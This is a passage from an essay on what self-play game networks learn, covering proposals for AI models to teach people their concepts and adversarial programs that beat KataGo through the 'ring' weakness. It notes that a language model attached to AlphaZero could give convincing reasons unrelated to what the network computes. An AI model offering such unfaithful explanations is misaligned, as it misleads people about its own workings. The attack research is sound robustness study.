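The grandmasters could study AlphaZero's lines but could not ask why it had rejected their own moves. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their moves against AlphaZero and see its replies. This would help with the problem raised in the Lichess review, because a player who understood an idea but missed a later move would soon find out.

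In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that a language model teach people its own concepts over a long conversation, while tracking what the learner knows and where they are confused. They borrow the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people learn best from tasks they can't quite do alone but can do with guidance. Been Kim also worked on the grandmaster experiment, and the paper extends it in an imagined example. A version of AlphaZero built on a language model finds that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. It then introduces a concept called "super_chess_37", sets puzzles around it and answers the player's questions.

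If a tutor described the concept behind 9.Bg5 as "provoking a weakness", a grandmaster would think of the phrase's usual meanings and might miss how the concept differs. The strange name avoids this, and the player can learn its meaning from examples and corrections, much as children learn most words.

Kim and colleagues propose this approach but report no experiment with chess players. They expect it to be hard to evaluate, because the learner's answers shape the lesson and no two conversations will be alike. Language models could stand in for learners in some tests, but their success, like that of the student networks, would not guarantee that a person could learn the same thing. Kim and colleagues also accept that a conversation may leave out important parts of what a model does, and that the approach depends on the model's cooperation.

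AlphaZero poses an additional difficulty because it has no language. A language model attached to it could give fluent, convincing reasons for 9.Bg5 that have nothing to do with what AlphaZero's network computes. A player might even improve by studying these reasons while learning little about the network. To check both the teaching and the explanation, researchers would have to test players on new positions without the language model's help, and separately test whether altering the supposed concept inside AlphaZero changes its choice of move in those positions.

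## Positions where self-play networks lack a concept people have

KataGo lacks most Go players' understanding of large groups of stones that form a ring. It often evaluates such a group as safe when the opponent is about to capture it, and it loses games this way to opponents that otherwise play badly.

### Life, death and rings

A group of stones stays on the board permanently if it has liberties that the opponent can never fill. Suppose Black has stones on a2, b2, c2, d2, b1 and d1 in the lower left corner of a Go board. The points a1 and c1 are empty, and white stones surround the group from outside. White cannot capture the group by playing on a1, because the white stone would have no liberties and Black would still have c1. White cannot capture by playing on c1 either, because Black would still have a1. The group has two eyes and is alive. If Black filled c1, White could play on a1,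 the last liberty, and capture all seven black stones.

A chain of black stones can run around the middle of the board and join up with itself, enclosing a small white group with two eyes, while more white stones surround the chain from outside. If the ring has no eyes and cannot make any, White can capture all of it by filling its liberties, the empty points beside it, one at a time. A person can work out how many moves this will take by following the ring around once, counting the liberties, and stopping at the starting stone.

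### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program, the adversary, to beat KataGo. The adversary learned much as AlphaZero does, except that it played against frozen copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

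Their first adversary won by getting KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early under the scoring rules used for computer Go. That mistake is mostly about scoring, and a simple rule against early passing stopped it. The researchers then trained a second adversary against KataGo with that rule in place, and it discovered the rings. It also beat KataGo without the rule:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games won by the adversary |
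|---|---|
| None | 100% of 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% of 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% of 50 |
| 10 million | 72% of 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than any person at 4,096 simulations per move. At 10 million, one move takes more than an hour on good consumer hardware. The adversary's win rate at 10 million comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%, but more search clearly does not solve the problem.

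The adversary plays poorly enough that human amateurs beat it. When KataGo loses to it, KataGo's predicted chance of winning is typically above 99% for most of the game. The prediction often falls sharply only one move before the adversary captures the ring.

People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and Go expert, learned it from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without a computer's help. Pelrine also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. By contrast, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, received a two-stone head start in a July 2026 match against KataGo and won two games to one, according to a Hong Kong news report, 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). David Wu, KataGo's developer, told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not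 "in the worst cases".

### A mistake that other programs share

Without any further training, the adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates probably understate the weakness, because the adversary's search still predicted KataGo's moves. In an online discussion of the attack, *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu reports testing ring positions by hand on Leela Zero, ELF and MiniGo, another replication of AlphaZero's method, and all three badly misjudged them. Human players have since used rings to beat several other programs, so separate networks can share the same error.

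Testing a probe on ordinary games would hardly reveal the mistake. Wu estimates that fewer than one game in 1,000 contains a large ring that isn't safe for some other reason. If a researcher drew 30,000 test positions from ordinary games, as McGrath and colleagues did for chess, about 30 at most would contain one. A network that got all of them wrong would lose only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy.

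### Attempts at repair

From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's self-play training games started from positions with a ring attack under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a KataGo network using just 32 simulations per move. But after further training against the repaired networks, the adversary started winning again, still by using rings.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three kinds of repair. The first was KataGo's own, which by then used more ring positions. The second was nine rounds of training. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary, and then the adversary trained against the improved KataGo. The third was a new self-play program built around a transformer instead of a convolutional network, so that distant points on the board could exchange information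 directly.

| Program attacked | Simulations per move | Games won by a newly trained adversary |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

Each repair worked much better against old attacks than new ones. After the nine rounds, KataGo could usually beat every earlier adversary. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train that version of KataGo, won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 simulations. Its win rate fell to 4% when KataGo used 4,096 simulations, so the repairs did make KataGo harder to beat.

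*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* compares a convolutional network with one that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. Each network played the original adversary 30 times from each of 24 openings that already contained a ring. The convolutional network lost 70.4% of these games and the mixed network lost 23.9%.

However, this adversary never trained against the mixed network. Tseng and colleagues' transformer program also lost only 2.5% of games to the original adversary at 512 simulations, but an adapted adversary beat it 78% of the time. The mixed network was also far from certain who would own the ring. On a scale from −1 to +1, its average squared error was 1.07, compared with 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1 for a network that predicted that every point was undecided.

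The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024, so the 56% figure may not hold today. KataGo's project site lists stronger networks from March and April 2026, and the program moved to transformers in August 2026. The experiment with the transformer program gives little reason to expect that the new architecture alone will remove the weakness.

### What goes wrong inside the network

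KataGo's errors seem to depend on the ring itself. Wu edited many misjudged positions so that the ends of the ring met only diagonally, which disconnects them in Go, while the group inside stayed surrounded. KataGo then judged the positions correctly. It made no difference whether the ring's liberties were mostly inside or outside.

Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations on two positions that differed by one stone, so that only one contained a complete ring. The activations were fairly similar up to layer 25, but a few channels differed strongly at layer 26. Training KataGo on ring positions changed the same channels in a similar way. These channels are worth studying, but the evidence is correlational, and the researchers did not find out what they compute.

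Wu has a more specific conjecture, that the network counts some liberties more than once. A convolutional network could count a group's liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone. Write *e*(*s*) for the number of empty points next to stone *s*, and *N*(*s*) for the stones connected to it. Leaving aside a correction for empty points that touch several stones, the total that *s* passes to its neighbour *t* is

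$$m_{s\to t}=e(s)+\sum_{u\in N(s),\;u\neq t} m_{u\to s}$$

Suppose a chain has four sections with 1, 0, 2 and 1 liberties. If the chain is a line, the running total correctly stops at 4 at the far end. If the last section joins the first, the count continues around the ring and reaches 8 after two laps. To avoid counting liberties twice, the network would have to track which stones it had already counted, as a person does. That takes more computation and would almost never matter in ordinary games. Small rings around a single eye are common, but a few layers are enough to recognise them.

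Wu put the chance that this account is broadly right at over 70%, but noted that there was no direct evidence for it. A member of a Go forum objects in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* that nobody has examined the network's internals to see whether it has a concept of living groups, let alone how it generalises.

Miscounting liberties also can't easily explain the whole failure. KataGo's input marks stones with one, two or three liberties, so the network receives the exact count shortly before a capture. Yet its evaluation often stays wrong until the last move. The network may be overestimating the ring's chances of survival for another reason, such as evaluating it as if it had eyes.

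The transformer program's losses also show that the failure doesn't require a purely convolutional design. Tseng and colleagues suggest that self-play is a likely remaining cause, since a program that plays only against itself may never explore such positions. But the two networks in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* learned from a million human games, and the convolutional one still misjudged rings. Self-play may make the problem worse, but it doesn't seem to be necessary either. Rings are rare in both human and self-play games, and that may matter more than who played the games.

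### Stones that should not matter

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, looked for mistakes in positions much closer to ordinary play. They took positions from recorded games and added one or two pointless stones, usually inside territory that already belonged to one side. A strong version of KataGo, with 800 simulations, acted as the judge. Write *V* for its estimate of the chance of winning from a position, and *Q* for its estimate after a particular move. An altered position *s′* counted as a success for the attack if

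$$|V(s)-V(s')|\le 0.1\quad\text{and}\quad |Q(s',a')-V(s')|\ge 0.5$$

where *s* is the original position and *a′* is the move that the tested program now prefers. In other words, the added stones hardly change who is winning, but the program chooses a move that lowers its chances by at least 50 percentage points. Its original move also had to remain good.

In one position, KataGo with 50 simulations correctly chose to kill a large white group. After the researchers added two irrelevant stones, KataGo instead saved four of its own stones elsewhere and let the white group live. They found at least one such blunder in 13 of 19 AlphaGo Zero games by adding stones in this way at the same search setting. Each game offered about 600,000 altered positions to try, so the result does not mean that blunders are common.

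Three amateur players checked 100 examples from all the experiments. They quickly agreed that the added stones were pointless in 90% of cases. They could recognise all the bad moves made by networks without search, but only 70% of those made by programs with search.

The cause was often the order of the moves. KataGo's input includes recent moves, and in self-play the last move usually matters, so it is a good guide to where to play next. In the example above, even the network without search found the right move when the history ended with White's last real move rather than an added stone. When Lan and colleagues averaged the network's policy over two orderings of the moves, one-stone attacks on KataGo without search succeeded in 58% of games, down from 84%.

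These failures are therefore weaker evidence of a missing concept than the rings are. KataGo can evidently recognise that the white group is capturable, but a misleading cue makes its policy favour other moves. Wang and colleagues also object that the altered history is unrealistic, because it implies that KataGo has just chosen a pointless move. The ring attack, by contrast, uses only legal moves in complete games.

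### A substitute or a gap in training?

KataGo may have learned a local substitute for the human concept of a living group, one that gives the same answers in ordinary games. Or it may have the general concept but too little experience of rings to apply it to them. The rarity of rings fits both explanations, because it could also be why the network never needed more than a substitute.

The strongest evidence for a missing concept is that training on rings helps quickly. Wu saw large changes in KataGo's evaluations within two months of adding the first ring positions. Developers had also used targeted countermeasures to fix an earlier weakness in the "flying dagger", a complicated corner opening, but an opening is a fairly specific sequence that a network could memorise.

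The later attacks suggest that KataGo learned a substitute for the general concept. If it had the concept and only needed to connect it to rings, practice with some rings should have helped with most others. Instead, new adversaries won by changing the ring's size or the shape of the group inside it. Tseng and colleagues say these differences are subtle to people and barely affect how hard the attack is to stop. But an adversary searches for the worst remaining cases, so it would also beat a network whose concept was fairly general but had a few gaps.

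People rarely meet large rings either. Wu says a notable case appears in top professional play only every few years. Yet players can easily explain to a novice how to avoid the trap, because they can state what a liberty is and count step by step. People also have blind spots, some of which networks share, such as turning down a winning sacrifice for the sake of safety. People may have worse weaknesses that no one has found, because nobody can play millions of games against a frozen copy of a grandmaster.

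In the discussion with Wu, one commenter takes the rings as evidence against a strong version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, because KataGo learned something very close to liberties but not identical. Wu replies that there may be two simple concepts: the set of empty points around a group, which is more elegant, and the running total, which is easier to compute. Ordinary games provide almost no data to distinguish them. If that is right, the concept a learner forms depends on its own limits as well as on the environment.

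An experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers would generate pairs of boards, one with a complete ring and one with a cut ring, keeping the number of liberties and the correct result the same. They would fit probes for liberties and for survival on ordinary groups, then test them on the rings. If the probes gave correct answers on rings while the value output was wrong, the network would have the information but fail to use it, as a gap in training predicts. If the liberty probe's count rose with each layer on complete rings only, that would support Wu's conjecture. They could then replace the inflated count with the one from the cut ring and see whether this corrected the evaluation.

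Researchers should also retrain copies of the network on rings of one size with one kind of group inside, then test them on randomly chosen rings of other kinds. Broad improvement would suggest a gap in training, while improvement only on similar rings would suggest that the network uses a collection of substitutes for the concept. A random sample would measure how far the improvement generalizes, whereas a new adversary would show only whether any weakness remains.
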